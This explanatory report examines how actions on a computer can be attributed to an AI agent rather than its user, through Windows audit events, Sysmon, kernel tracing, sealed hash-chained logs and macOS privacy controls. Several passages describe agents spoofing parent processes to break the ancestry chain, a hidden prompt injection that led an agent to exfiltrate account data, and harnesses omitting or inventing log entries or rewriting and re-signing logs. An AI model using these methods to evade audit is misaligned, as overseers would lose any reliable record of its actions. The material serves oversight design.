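A scheduled task can carry out an agent's request hours later. Suppose the agent creates a task at 14:02 to delete the spreadsheet at 18:00. At 18:00, the Task Scheduler service starts the program under Maya's account, and the new process doesn't descend from the agent's. To keep the mark, Windows would have to store it with the task and apply it to the new process. Otherwise, an investigator would have to find event 4698, which records a task's creation if the right auditing is on, and connect it to the agent's process.

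### Maya's log with a mark

Suppose Windows had such a mark and copied it only into event 4688, as it does with the integrity level. If the agent had used PowerShell and curl with full auditing on, the log would look roughly like this (the mark and its format are invented).

| Time | Event | Account and Logon ID | Program | Agent mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 08:55:12 | 4624, sign-in | maya, 0x5a31f | svchost.exe | no such field |
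| 13:58:40 | 4688, program start | maya, 0x5a31f | agent.exe | tidy-agent, session 7c4f |
| 14:02:07 | 4688, program start | maya, 0x5a31f | powershell.exe | tidy-agent, session 7c4f |
| 14:02:08 | 4688, program start | maya, 0x5a31f | curl.exe | tidy-agent, session 7c4f |
| 14:02:08 | 4663, file read | maya, 0x5a31f | curl.exe | no such field |
| 14:02:09 | 5156, connection | no such field | curl.exe | no such field |
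| 14:02:11 | 4663, file deletion | maya, 0x5a31f | powershell.exe | no such field |

An investigator could match the last three rows to the marked program starts by process ID. If Maya had typed the same commands in her own PowerShell window, the mark would be missing. If two agents were running at once, each in its own process, the session identifier would show which one had deleted the file.

By default, however, the Security log would not record the mark, though it would at least record a separate agent account's sign-in.

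If the agent had deleted the online copy instead, the storage service could record Maya as the subject and the agent as the actor, but the synchronised deletion on her laptop would not be marked as the agent's. An investigator would have to compare the service's log with the laptop's to connect the two deletions. Microsoft's Entrabot project still lists a shared audit store for agents' actions across operating systems as an open research question.

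## The case for inferring the actor from system activity

An agent account or a mark helps only if somebody has set one up for that agent, whereas inference requires nothing of the agent. The operating system and security software record what programs do, and an investigator or a detection tool uses those records to work out whether an agent performed an action. The agent's maker doesn't have to cooperate, and Maya's company doesn't have to know that she installed the agent.

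Many agents have nobody to register them. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that a working agent can be written in a few dozen lines of Python, with no installer, product name or signature. They also cite a vendor's count of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. An agent that a user is hiding or an attacker has planted won't label itself either, but it still has to go through the operating system to open files, start programs and use the network.

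### From the deleted file to the sign-in

An investigator can reconstruct process ancestry from the Security log, but Windows reuses process IDs, so the investigator must check every match against the timestamps. Sysmon, Microsoft's tool for detailed activity logging, avoids this problem. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* explains that Sysmon gives each process a globally unique identifier (GUID), which still identifies that process after Windows reuses its process ID. Sysmon used to be a separate download. TurboGeek's *Windows 11 Now Has Built-In Sysmon* reports that it became an optional Windows feature with the March 2026 update.

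It is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Enable and configure Sysmon in Windows*, an administrator has to install it and can choose in a configuration file which events to keep. Suppose Maya's company had done this and included file deletions. Starting from the missing spreadsheet, an investigator would work backwards (the identifiers are invented):

1. Event 26, a file deletion at 14:02:11, names payroll.xlsx, powershell.exe and process GUID a3.
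2. Event 1, a program start at 14:02:07, has the same GUID a3. It gives PowerShell's full command line and names its parent as agent.exe, GUID a2.
3. Another event 1, at 13:58:40, records the start of a2. Its parent is explorer.exe, and its Logon ID is 0x5a31f.
4. Event 4624 in the Security log has the same Logon ID and records Maya's sign-in at 08:55.

The first step is easier than in the Security log, where the investigator had to match two events by handle ID. As Detection Wiki's *Event ID 26* shows, Sysmon puts the file name and the process GUID in one event. The program-start event also helps if someone has renamed agent.exe, because its fields, which Detection Wiki's *Event ID 1* lists, include the program's original file name and a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. (An administrator's trail can have an extra step. Windows may give an administrator two linked logon sessions,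 and Techbrunch, an online security guide, notes that event 4624 records the link.)

For the upload, Sysmon can record curl.exe's connection and the server name it looked up. Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* says connection events are off by default because of their volume. It lists no event for a program reading an ordinary file, so the evidence that curl.exe read the spreadsheet would still have to come from event 4663.

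Endpoint detection software, which records and analyses activity on individual computers, collects similar evidence. Elastic, a security company, reports that both it and Microsoft, in Defender for Endpoint, prefer event tracing in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, to hooks placed inside the program being monitored. A program can tamper with a hook in its own memory much more easily than with the kernel's events.

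Windows recorded every link in Maya's chain, but not that agent.exe is a harness or that it starts a shell only when the model asks for one. The investigator has to supply those two facts and could be wrong about either. Some coding agents run inside an editor that also has a terminal window, and a command Maya typed there would descend from the same editor as a command from the agent. The command line is a weak clue to who issued a command. A harness often starts a shell for one command and includes that command on the shell's command line, whereas a person usually opens a shell and types into it, but build tools also start shells for single commands.

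An agent can also break the chain by naming explorer.exe as the parent of a new process. It would first have to open the explorer.exe process, which Sysmon can log as an event. But Microsoft warns that events of this type are noisy and suggests filtering them, so a company might well not have kept the relevant one.

### Recognising an agent

The program agent.exe holds a connection to a remote service and runs shell commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that an investigator who doesn't already know it is an agent can't identify it as one from this pattern. They describe a running program by its behaviour β, such as its process tree and the timing of its connections, and its identities ι, such as its product name and the services it contacts. Programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector *f* that uses only behaviour must then give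 f(*a*) = f(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* is an ordinary script, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*.

The researchers tested 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads on one workstation, running each five times. Two simple rules, based on a secure web connection and a shell among the program's descendants, flagged every twin. The researchers' tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service is in a catalogue of model providers. It flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs.

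The argument is logically sound, but it applies only to exact twins, which share all their behaviour by definition. Real agents may not have exact twins. Canale and Soulis concede that a better detector might use the rhythm in which a model's answer streams in, or the short delay between the end of an answer and the next command, but they tested neither.

Relying on the service's identity also has weaknesses. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector often has to look for the provider's name in Windows' temporary store of recent name lookups, which keeps it for only one to five minutes. A scan caught an intermittent agent about one time in three. Sysmon's continuous record of name lookups should reduce these misses. The tool also missed very short-lived agents, agents that reached a model through an unlisted relay, and agents inside the Windows Subsystem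 for Linux, which runs Linux programs in a virtual machine.

Microsoft offers this kind of discovery in Agent 365. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) describes how the product combines software inventories with signals from running programs, gathered by Defender, Intune and Entra, to identify "supported" local agents on Windows. The limit to supported agents matters because a system can record an unregistered agent's actions without a list of known agents, but it usually needs such a list to recognise the agent.

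Intune's inventory covers only applications installed as registered Windows programs or from the Microsoft Store, and Microsoft acknowledges that agents don't always correspond one-to-one with a host application. One agent may run in several editors, and one editor may host several agents. Companies can restrict unwanted software with a policy that is in preview, but the policy can't target editor extensions, standalone executables or packages from npm, a common source of JavaScript programs. Many coding agents are distributed in these forms.

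The policy also applies to the whole device. If Intune finds the unwanted application, the company can block the device from its protected resources, even while the agent is idle. Maya would lose her own access along with the agent's, which is the problem Microsoft's agent-specific controls are meant to solve.

### Joining the model's words to the system's events

Finding an agent on Maya's laptop doesn't show that it deleted the spreadsheet. An instruction in the model's output to delete the file, followed by the deletion itself, would be better evidence. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a Linux system that looks for such pairs.

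AgentSight uses eBPF, which lets an administrator load small, safety-checked programs into the running Linux kernel. Some of its probes monitor the functions that programs use to encrypt and decrypt network traffic, capturing prompts before encryption and the model's answers after decryption. Others monitor system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel to open files, start other programs or connect to servers. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.

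AgentSight then uses three signals to link an answer to an event:

- Ancestry: the process that acted descends from the agent.
- Timing: the event came within a short window after the answer, set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Matching content: a file name, web address or command in the answer reappears in the system call.

A second AI model reads the resulting trace and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

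In one case study, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt that made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37 and connected the page to the upload, and the second model flagged an attack. In the other two case studies, AgentSight found an agent repeating a failed search and a team of six agents blocking one another's access to files. All three are demonstrations, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often AgentSight makes wrong links or misses real ones.

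The content match would be valuable in Maya's case. If she typed the deletion into the agent's own terminal window, the process ancestry could look the same, but no answer from the model would contain the command. The timing signal is less dependable because many coding agents ask the user to approve a command. If Maya took ten seconds to click "yes", the deletion would fall far outside the window. An agent using a model on the same computer might also send its messages unencrypted, and probes on the encryption functions would then capture nothing.

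AgentSight also misses actions that happen later or outside the agent's process tree. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling files as well as processes. It gives each new prompt an identifier in the kernel. The identifier passes from a process to its child processes and the files it writes, and from a file to any process that later opens it. In the paper's test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour. When the scheduler ran the script, AgentLoupe traced the resulting network connection back to the original request. A Windows equivalent could link a deletion scheduled for 18:00 to the agent that scheduled it.

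*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method without reading the model's messages. The system followed a file from an agent's script to an unrelated program that read it after it was renamed. It succeeded in all 30 runs of each of two versions on each of two computers. The labels disappear when the computer restarts or when the kernel drops its record of the file from memory.

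Labels that spread through files can also cause the opposite error, attributing a person's action to the agent. Suppose Maya opens a report that the agent has edited, then uses the same program to save changes to her own file. Under either system's basic rules, the program would pick up the agent's label from the report and pass it to her file. AgentLoupe limits this with expiry times and rules against mixing sessions, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds false links or misses real ones.

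Wong and Chen (2026) are more cautious in *ExecWeave*, arguing that a false attribution "can be more damaging than an explicit unknown" because it can blame one agent for what another did. When an agent reports running a command, ExecWeave looks for processes that started within about three seconds and fit the command. It links the report to a process only if exactly one fits, and marks the link as an inference.

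This rule can still fail if ExecWeave misses the real process and detects only one similar process, because it then links the wrong one with no sign of ambiguity. Its portable version checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss short-lived ones. It detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs when checking every 20 milliseconds, and in none when checking every half second.

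The four projects measured cost more thoroughly than accuracy:

| System | Added running time | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSight | 0.4–4.9% | Three coding tasks, three runs each |
| AgentLoupe | 4.5–8.0% | Three coding tasks, five runs each |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2–3.5% | Artificial bursts of program starts and file operations |
| ExecWeave, portable version | 62–409% | Artificial tasks with many files and child processes |

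The workloads differ too much to rank the four by overhead, but ExecWeave's would be hard to accept on an office laptop all day. ExecWeave is the only one with a Windows version, but Wong and Chen took their measurements on Linux. The portable version's file notifications don't identify the process that changed a file, so on Maya's laptop it would add little to what Sysmon already records.

### The gap between an event and a task

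Like the Windows events, a system call can show that a process deleted payroll.xlsx, but not why. Zhang (2026) claims in *Right to History* that auditd (Linux's standard audit service) and eBPF tracing work at the level of system calls and so can't link actions to what an agent was doing. Zhang gives this as a reason for building a different kind of record, but doesn't test the tracing tools against that record.

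The claim is right about system calls alone, and Cui and colleagues concede that Agent-Warden lacks the context of the prompts. But the claim is too strong for eBPF in general. AgentSight had used eBPF to capture prompts and answers six months earlier, and AgentLoupe ties events to individual prompts. Tying events to prompts could separate two agent sessions inside one program, which process ancestry can't do.

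Even when the user's request is on record, deciding whether it covers a particular action takes judgement. People could reasonably disagree about whether "Tidy my Documents folder" covers deleting an old payroll file. AgentSight leaves this judgement to a second model, which can also be wrong. That model has to read any instructions planted in the trace, so an attacker could try to mislead it too.

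A tool that captures every prompt and answer also intrudes on privacy, because it will collect passwords, personal messages and the contents of confidential files, including much that has nothing to do with an incident.

### Simulated clicks and keystrokes

When an agent deletes a file by operating the screen, the process ancestry leads only to the file manager. But Windows has useful information at that moment, because it flags keystrokes as injected when a program simulates them with the function described in Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes this flag and another for input from a less trusted process. Windows has a similar flag for the mouse.

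A program can read the flag only if it is monitoring keyboard input when the key event arrives. The flag doesn't identify the program that injected the keystroke. A harness could put its own number in a spare field, but any other program could use the same number.

No standard Windows audit log appears to keep the flag. None of the Security events described earlier has a field for it, and Microsoft's list of Sysmon events includes none for keyboard or mouse input. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, relies on indirect signs in its *Detection Strategy for Input Injection*. In the Windows part, these are newly connected USB devices, program starts and PowerShell commands (reproduced in Y-Security, 2025). Windows' more detailed kernel tracing covers some keyboard activity. *Windows.Detection.Keylogger* (Gittins) uses three of its events to catch programs that secretly read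 keystrokes, but those events don't record who injected a keystroke. A security product could monitor input and save the flag itself.

Even if the flag were saved, it would be poor evidence of an AI agent. Accessibility programs can use the same function to press keys for people who have difficulty with a keyboard, and Microsoft documents its use for entering text from handwriting and voice recognition. If Maya dictated her emails, a rule that treated injected input as an agent's would wrongly attribute them to an agent.

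The flag can also miss agents. Microsoft (2025) advises developers who want to control another program to first try UI Automation, an interface that screen readers also use. An agent can use it to press a button without producing a keystroke or click for Windows to flag.

How input is entered may reveal more about the actor than where the input comes from. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared how people and AI agents type, scroll and move the mouse on websites. In a test, its method detected all seven browsing agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web security company, detected one. A similar method might work on a desktop, but an employer would have to record the fine timing of its employees' typing and mouse movements all day, and an agent's developer could make its input look more human.

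## The case for a sealed record that the agent cannot write

An agent's transcript is usually the most informative record of what it did and why. According to Pirch and colleagues, it typically includes the results of tool calls and the model's intermediate reasoning. If Maya's agent deleted the payroll spreadsheet because of an instruction in a document, the transcript should contain the document's text shortly before the tool call, while Windows events have no place for that text.

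The transcript is also easy to falsify, because other programs running under Maya's account can normally change it, including shell commands the agent runs. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three widely used coding agents trust their own stored records even when someone has forged them.

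One answer is to keep the record where the agent can't write to it, and to seal it so that anyone can check whether somebody else has changed it.

### Microsoft's aim and its status

Microsoft wants Windows to be able to verify the activities that agents log "with a tamper-evident audit log". Read literally, this means that the agent keeps its own log and Windows checks it against a second one. Microsoft could also mean that Windows should seal the agent's log.

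As of early December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published a design, format or release date for the tamper-evident log. It last updated the page containing the principle in December 2025. When it set out its Windows security work for agents in June 2026, it did not give the log its own heading.

The closest thing to a sealed record that Microsoft has announced is a log of agents' interactions with connectors. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025), all communication between agents and the connectors in Windows' connector registry goes through a Windows proxy, which logs every interaction. The proxy is a sensible place for a record because it sits outside the agent. But if Maya's agent runs PowerShell directly, its commands don't pass through the proxy. It's also unclear whether the proxy's log is tamper-evident.

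### Hash chains

Most sealed logs rely on a hash function, H, which turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the data gives an unrelated value. The designs below assume that nobody can find two different inputs with the same value.

In a hash chain, the hash of each log entry e(i) also covers the hash of the entry before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1) || e(i))
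```

The symbol || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. A very short transcript from Maya's agent might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| i | Entry e(i) | Hash h(i) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13:58:52, user's request: "Tidy my Documents folder" | 5b2e |
| 2 | 14:02:06, tool call: PowerShell command to upload and delete payroll.xlsx | c970 |
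| 3 | 14:02:11, tool result: command finished | 1fa4 |

Suppose someone edits entry 2 so that the command appears to be a request from Maya. The edited entry now hashes to 77d0, which doesn't match the stored c970. If they store 77d0 instead, the check fails at entry 3, because entry 3's hash, 1fa4, was calculated from c970.

However, a forger who can write to the whole file can recalculate the hash of entry 3 as well and leave a valid chain. The calculation needs no secret and takes a fraction of a second. The forger could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. In a file that the agent can change, a hash chain catches accidental damage and careless editing but little else.

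### Keys that the computer erases

A secret key makes forgery harder, but an intruder who takes over the computer may find the key there. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey published a way to protect the entries written before the break-in. In simplified form, the logging program and a trusted server start with the same secret key, k(1). For each entry, the program uses the current key to calculate a tag, t(i), with a function called a message authentication code (MAC). Nobody can produce the right tag without the key. The program then calculates the next key and erases the old one:

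```
t(i)   = MAC(k(i), h(i))
k(i+1) = H(k(i))
```

After entry 3, the laptop holds only k(4). An intruder who steals that key can't calculate k(2) from it, so they can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 2. The server can calculate every key from k(1) and check every tag.

The intruder can still use k(4) to write false entries from then on. They can also delete entry 3, but they can't forge a replacement, so the log would have to stop at entry 2. The server would detect the deletion only if it expected more entries.

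The security of an agent's log also depends on which program holds the key. If the harness writes the log under Maya's account, the agent may be able to read k(1) before the first entry and forge everything that follows. The logging program therefore needs its own account or some other protection from the agent.

### Merkle trees

To check a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate it from the start, which means reading every entry. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, so that an auditor can check one entry without seeing the others. For the same three entries, the tree looks like this:

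```
L(i) = H(0x00 || e(i))            for i = 1, 2, 3
N    = H(0x01 || L(1) || L(2))
R    = H(0x01 || N || L(3))
```

The root, R, depends on all three entries. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, Maya's company gives the auditor entry 2 and the hashes L(1) and L(3). The auditor calculates L(2), then N, then R, and compares the result with a root they already trust. They never see Maya's request or the command's output, but they could guess a short, predictable entry and confirm the guess by hashing it.

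The auditor can also use the tree to check that a log has only grown. If the auditor saved the root N when the log had two entries, the company supplies L(3), and the auditor checks that N and L(3) together give R.

A Merkle tree is no harder to rebuild than a hash chain. Someone who can replace both the entries and the root can make a new tree that passes every check.

### Checkpoints held by someone else

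The auditor therefore needs a root that the forger can't replace. A checkpoint is a short, usually signed statement of a log's entry count and its latest root or chain hash. The logging program sends it to another party, such as a company server. If the server received "3 entries, root R" at 14:03, nobody could later change the command or cut off the result without causing a mismatch. Two people who suspect they have seen different versions of the log can also compare checkpoints.

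A checkpoint protects only what the log contained when the program sent it, so it doesn't protect against a forger who edits the log before then, at 14:02:30. It also can't restore deleted entries, so the company needs a copy of them.

The table shows how the methods would deal with different kinds of tampering in the example. A Merkle tree without an outside root does no better than the plain chain, so it has no column.

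| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With erased keys | With an outside checkpoint after entry 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit entry 2 only | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edit entry 2 and recalculate the later hashes | Missed | Detected if the program had already erased k(2) | Detected |
| Cut off entry 3 | Missed | Detected if the server expects a third entry | Detected |
| Take over the logging program and add a false entry 4 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
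| Never log the PowerShell command | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### Microsoft's toolkit for developers

Microsoft has published a detailed format for a sealed agent log, but for developers' own agents rather than for Windows. The *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* is a draft for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, and the company's tutorial *Audit Logging & Compliance* shows developers how to install the toolkit as Python packages. Nothing yet indicates that the planned Windows log will use this format.

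Each entry names the agent, its action and the outcome. The entry's hash covers nine fields, one of which is the previous entry's hash, and the toolkit also builds a Merkle tree. But Microsoft warns that someone could change certain optional fields, including the identity of whoever approved the action, without breaking the chain. It plans to include those fields in the hash in version 1.1.

The session identifier isn't among the nine fields either. If Maya had two sessions running with the same agent identity, someone could move the deletion from one to the other and the chain would still verify.

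The toolkit can also lose events, because it exports them through a queue that holds 1,024 by default and discards the oldest when full. The function for sending checkpoints to an outside service doesn't work yet and only marks them as "local".

### Right to History

In *Right to History*, Zhang argues that people who run agents on their own computers are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what those agents do. No service provider keeps a record for them, so Zhang presents PunkGo, a program that keeps a sealed log.

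An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent is allowed to act on that target and has enough resource budget left. PunkGo then adds the action to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash. The user can make PunkGo hold certain kinds of action until a person approves them. PunkGo logs both the approval request and the answer, so an investigator could see whether anyone had approved deleting the payroll spreadsheet.

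Zhang tested PunkGo on a Windows 11 desktop. Recording an action took a median of 1.3 milliseconds or less, and the program could handle about 400 actions a second, far more than a personal agent needs. Proving that a log of 10,000 entries contained a particular entry took 14 hashes (448 bytes) and about 19 milliseconds. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because PunkGo reloads all the stored hashes each time it adds an entry. To test the seal, Zhang bypassed PunkGo and altered one of five entries in its database. The proof for that entry then failed.

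PunkGo records what agents report, which may not be what they did. An agent runs each command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format, but not that they correspond to anything real. Maya's agent could upload the spreadsheet and report that it had listed a folder, or report nothing at all. Zhang compares this to the public logs of website certificates, which record what an issuer has claimed, whether or not it is true.

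The log also leaves out attempts that PunkGo refuses. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of them outside the agent's permissions, and the log recorded only the other 15. An investigator would want to know if an agent had tried to reach payroll files and failed. Zhang suggests logging refusals as an optional extension.

A user with full control of the computer can stop PunkGo, change its database and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this case from the design's guarantees and suggests outside checkpoints and special hardware as later defences. PunkGo can already export signed checkpoints, but somebody has to publish them or store them elsewhere. An agent may not need administrator rights to alter the log. PunkGo is an ordinary program, so if it ran under Maya's account, an agent under the same account might be able to edit its database.

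### Auditable Agents

A recorder between the model and its tools can log the agent's actions without relying on the agent to report them. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such recorder, called Aegis. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a policy, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. Aegis then records the decision in a signed hash chain. Blocked calls stay on record, unlike refusals in PunkGo.

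Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to answer, so users would hardly notice. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The security test is modest, but the results show that recording calls before they run is practical.

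Aegis is part of a broader argument about what makes an agent auditable. Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor must be able to establish:

- what the agent did
- the context in which it acted
- whether the action followed the relevant policy
- who or what was responsible
- whether the evidence is trustworthy

One scale rates the trustworthiness of evidence from 0 to 3. A log at level 0 has no protection, and a log at level 1 is append-only. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. Aegis reaches level 3, but the scale doesn't consider where the log is stored or who holds the signing key. If Maya's agent could read the key, it could rewrite the log and sign it again, and the altered log would still look like level 3.

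Nian and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis only partly establishes responsibility. It records the session and whatever made the call, but not the full chain from the user through any other agents. A tool call can also reveal very little about its effects. If Maya's agent calls a tool to run tidy.ps1, Aegis can record the call without recording each file the script deletes.

Better analysis later can't make up for missing records. Nian and colleagues also discuss hiding a statistical signal in a passage's wording to identify which of several agents wrote it. This signal can help when the logs are lost, but it can't supply a field that nobody recorded or repair an altered record.

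### Draft standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, has a draft that would require sealed records for agents. In the July version, Kasselman (2026) and co-authors from Amazon, OpenAI and other companies write that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". Each record must name the agent, the user it acts for (if any), the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time, so it would name both Maya and her agent. The section on audit records doesn't prescribe a sealing method, so a developer might argue that a plain hash chain is enough.

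An IETF working group published its own version in September. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the minimum fields include the action but not the details that determine its effect, so a record could show that an agent sent an email but omit the recipient. The IETF document is still a work in progress, and its "MUST" requirements are not legally binding.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more specific log format to the IETF, with a hash chain and optional signatures "for non-repudiation". A signature would show which key signed an entry, but Microsoft's non-repudiation goal is to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If the harness wrongly logged a command as Maya's, signing the entry would make the error look more official without correcting it.

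Another individual proposal, on the IETF's site, goes further and calls for evidence that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

### Events that nobody logged

Detecting omissions is much harder than detecting changes. Zhao gives the example of a company whose agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The seal doesn't help to determine whether the agent sent the fourth without going through its logging code, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account.

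Zhao proves that, however well an agent's log is sealed, no method can reliably conclude from that log alone that the agent took only permitted actions. An agent might take two permitted actions and log both. It might instead take those two actions and a forbidden one, and log only the permitted two. The entries, signatures and checkpoints would be the same in both cases, so any method that reads only those records must reach the same conclusion. A method that concluded "the agent took only permitted actions" would be wrong in the second case.

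In Maya's case, this makes the log more useful for showing that the agent acted than for showing that it didn't. A genuine entry for the PowerShell command would be strong evidence that the agent deleted the spreadsheet. A missing entry would be only weak evidence that Maya deleted it herself, unless the investigator had another reason to think the log was complete.

Zhao's proof assumes that the agent's log may omit actions but never invents them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both omission and invention. They added a hash chain to one harness's record and made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. In the same way, a harness could invent a request from Maya to delete the spreadsheet, and the seal would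 protect that false entry.

The problem is widespread, since the harness was the only writer of the record in all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined. A harness can also lose information without being malicious. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, it lost replies in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, and the records still looked complete.

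Reading the records carefully isn't enough to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues altered 115 records and asked AI models and people to pick them out. One model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean ones. The human panel caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

A second record worked far better. The researchers ran the harnesses in a sandbox that kept its own ledger of the processes that ran and the messages between harness and model. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record, counting anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the harness's record as a fabrication. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

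On Maya's laptop, kernel tracing could provide a second record of what the agent did to files and processes. The company that runs the model might also have stored copies of the model calls. In the researchers' test, such copies matched the ledger exactly. They would show whether the model's output included a request for the deletion, but not whether the harness carried it out.

The second record also needs protection, and it captures only what passes through the point being monitored. The researchers controlled their whole sandbox, but an agent on an ordinary laptop can reach a file in many ways. Still, these results support the literal reading of Microsoft's principle. Windows could find at least some of the agent's omissions and inventions by keeping its own log and comparing it with the agent's, whereas sealing the agent's log would only preserve them.

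### Administrators and the log

Such a Windows log would need protection from the computer's own administrators. An administrator can currently clear the Security log. Windows then writes event 1102, which records the account that cleared it, but the earlier entries are gone unless somebody has a copy. If Maya were an administrator and her agent ran with her full rights, the agent could clear the log too, and event 1102 would record her account.

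This fits awkwardly with another of Microsoft's principles, that administrators should have no special access to an agent acting for someone else. Microsoft (2025) also said that administrators would use "familiar account and event log management tools" to manage and observe what agents do under their own accounts. The principle concerns access to the agent, so it may not extend to its records. But if the administrator were a suspect in the loss of Maya's spreadsheet, keeping them out of her agent would help little while they could still erase its records.

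If logs can't be deleted, disks fill up, and a sealed transcript may contain personal information that a company later has to delete. Zhang suggests encrypting the entries with separate keys. Destroying a key would make the entries it protects unreadable while leaving the hashes intact, though PunkGo doesn't do this yet.

A more practical approach is to let administrators clear the log but prevent them from hiding it. Windows can already forward events to another computer. A company could put that computer under the control of someone who doesn't administer Maya's laptop, and send its checkpoints there too. An administrator of the laptop could still stop the forwarding, but the other computer would show when events stopped arriving.

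On a home computer, the owner is usually the administrator, and there may be nobody else to hold a checkpoint. Microsoft could hold it and would need only a count and a hash, not the log itself. But the owner would then be relying on the company that also makes the operating system and, in Copilot's case, the agent.

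## What macOS and Linux can and cannot attribute

If Maya had a Mac or a Linux computer, her agent would normally act under her account too. Both systems give each account a numeric user ID, and a process passes that ID to any process it starts. A Mac records less than Windows until someone installs security software, which then receives some useful extra details. Linux also records little by default, but an administrator can already set up its audit trail to record both the person and the agent.

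### What a Mac keeps by default

Macs used to have a close equivalent of the Windows Security log, called OpenBSM. McAfee Research built it for Apple in 2004, using a record format from Sun Microsystems. Apple's *AUDITD(8)*, the manual page for the program that manages these logs, says that Apple deprecated the system in macOS 11, disabled it in macOS 14 and will remove it in a future version. The manual supplied with macOS 15.2 still explains how to turn it back on, which takes administrator rights and a restart, but a company would be unwise to build anything new on it because Apple doesn't say which version will drop it. Its records also identify actors by user ID, so they would name Maya.

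The unified log is still on by default. It collects diagnostic messages from applications and the system, mostly to help developers find faults. Many messages last only a few days, and macOS hides some private details.

The most useful entries for attribution in the macOS unified log come from Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), the system behind the Mac's privacy prompts. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), when an app in macOS 26.4 tries to list or read files in a protected folder such as Documents, macOS passes the request to a sandbox service, which checks with TCC whether the app has permission. The company's companion article ranks TCC among the largest contributors to the log.

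But these checks cover only reading. An app needs only ordinary file permissions to write to Documents, and presumably to delete from it. The log for 14:02 might therefore show a program's request to read Maya's folder but nothing about the missing spreadsheet.

TCC also distinguishes files the user picks from files a program opens by itself. If Maya chooses a file in the Open dialog or double-clicks it, a separate system service approves the request automatically. This is a rare operating system feature designed to recognise a person's intent. But an agent that clicks through the same dialog would presumably count as the person.

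### The responsible process

Many command-line tools have no window in which to show a privacy prompt, so macOS looks for an app to treat as responsible for them, known as the responsible process.

Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process* demonstrates the rule with a small program that asks for access to the user's calendar. The permission prompt named the program when the developer opened it from the Finder, the Mac's file manager, but named iTerm, a terminal app, when the developer started it from there. According to an extract in Michael Tsai's blog post of the same title, Qt Creator, a programming tool, became responsible for every application that developers launched from it.

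For agents, the effect of the rule depends on how the user starts them:

- If Maya starts a command-line agent in Terminal, Terminal is responsible for the agent's commands and also for those she types herself.
- If the agent runs inside an editor, the editor is normally responsible for the agent and for anything Maya runs in its terminal panel.
- If the agent is a desktop app, it is normally responsible for the shells and other tools it starts, so its name appears even when several processes separate it from the action.

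The desktop app's actions are the easiest to attribute, because macOS has already traced the process ancestry. The command-line agent's actions are the hardest, and it also shares permissions with other tools. The Eclectic Light Company points out that giving Terminal access to the whole disk gives it to every tool that runs there. Maya may have granted that access years ago for another purpose.

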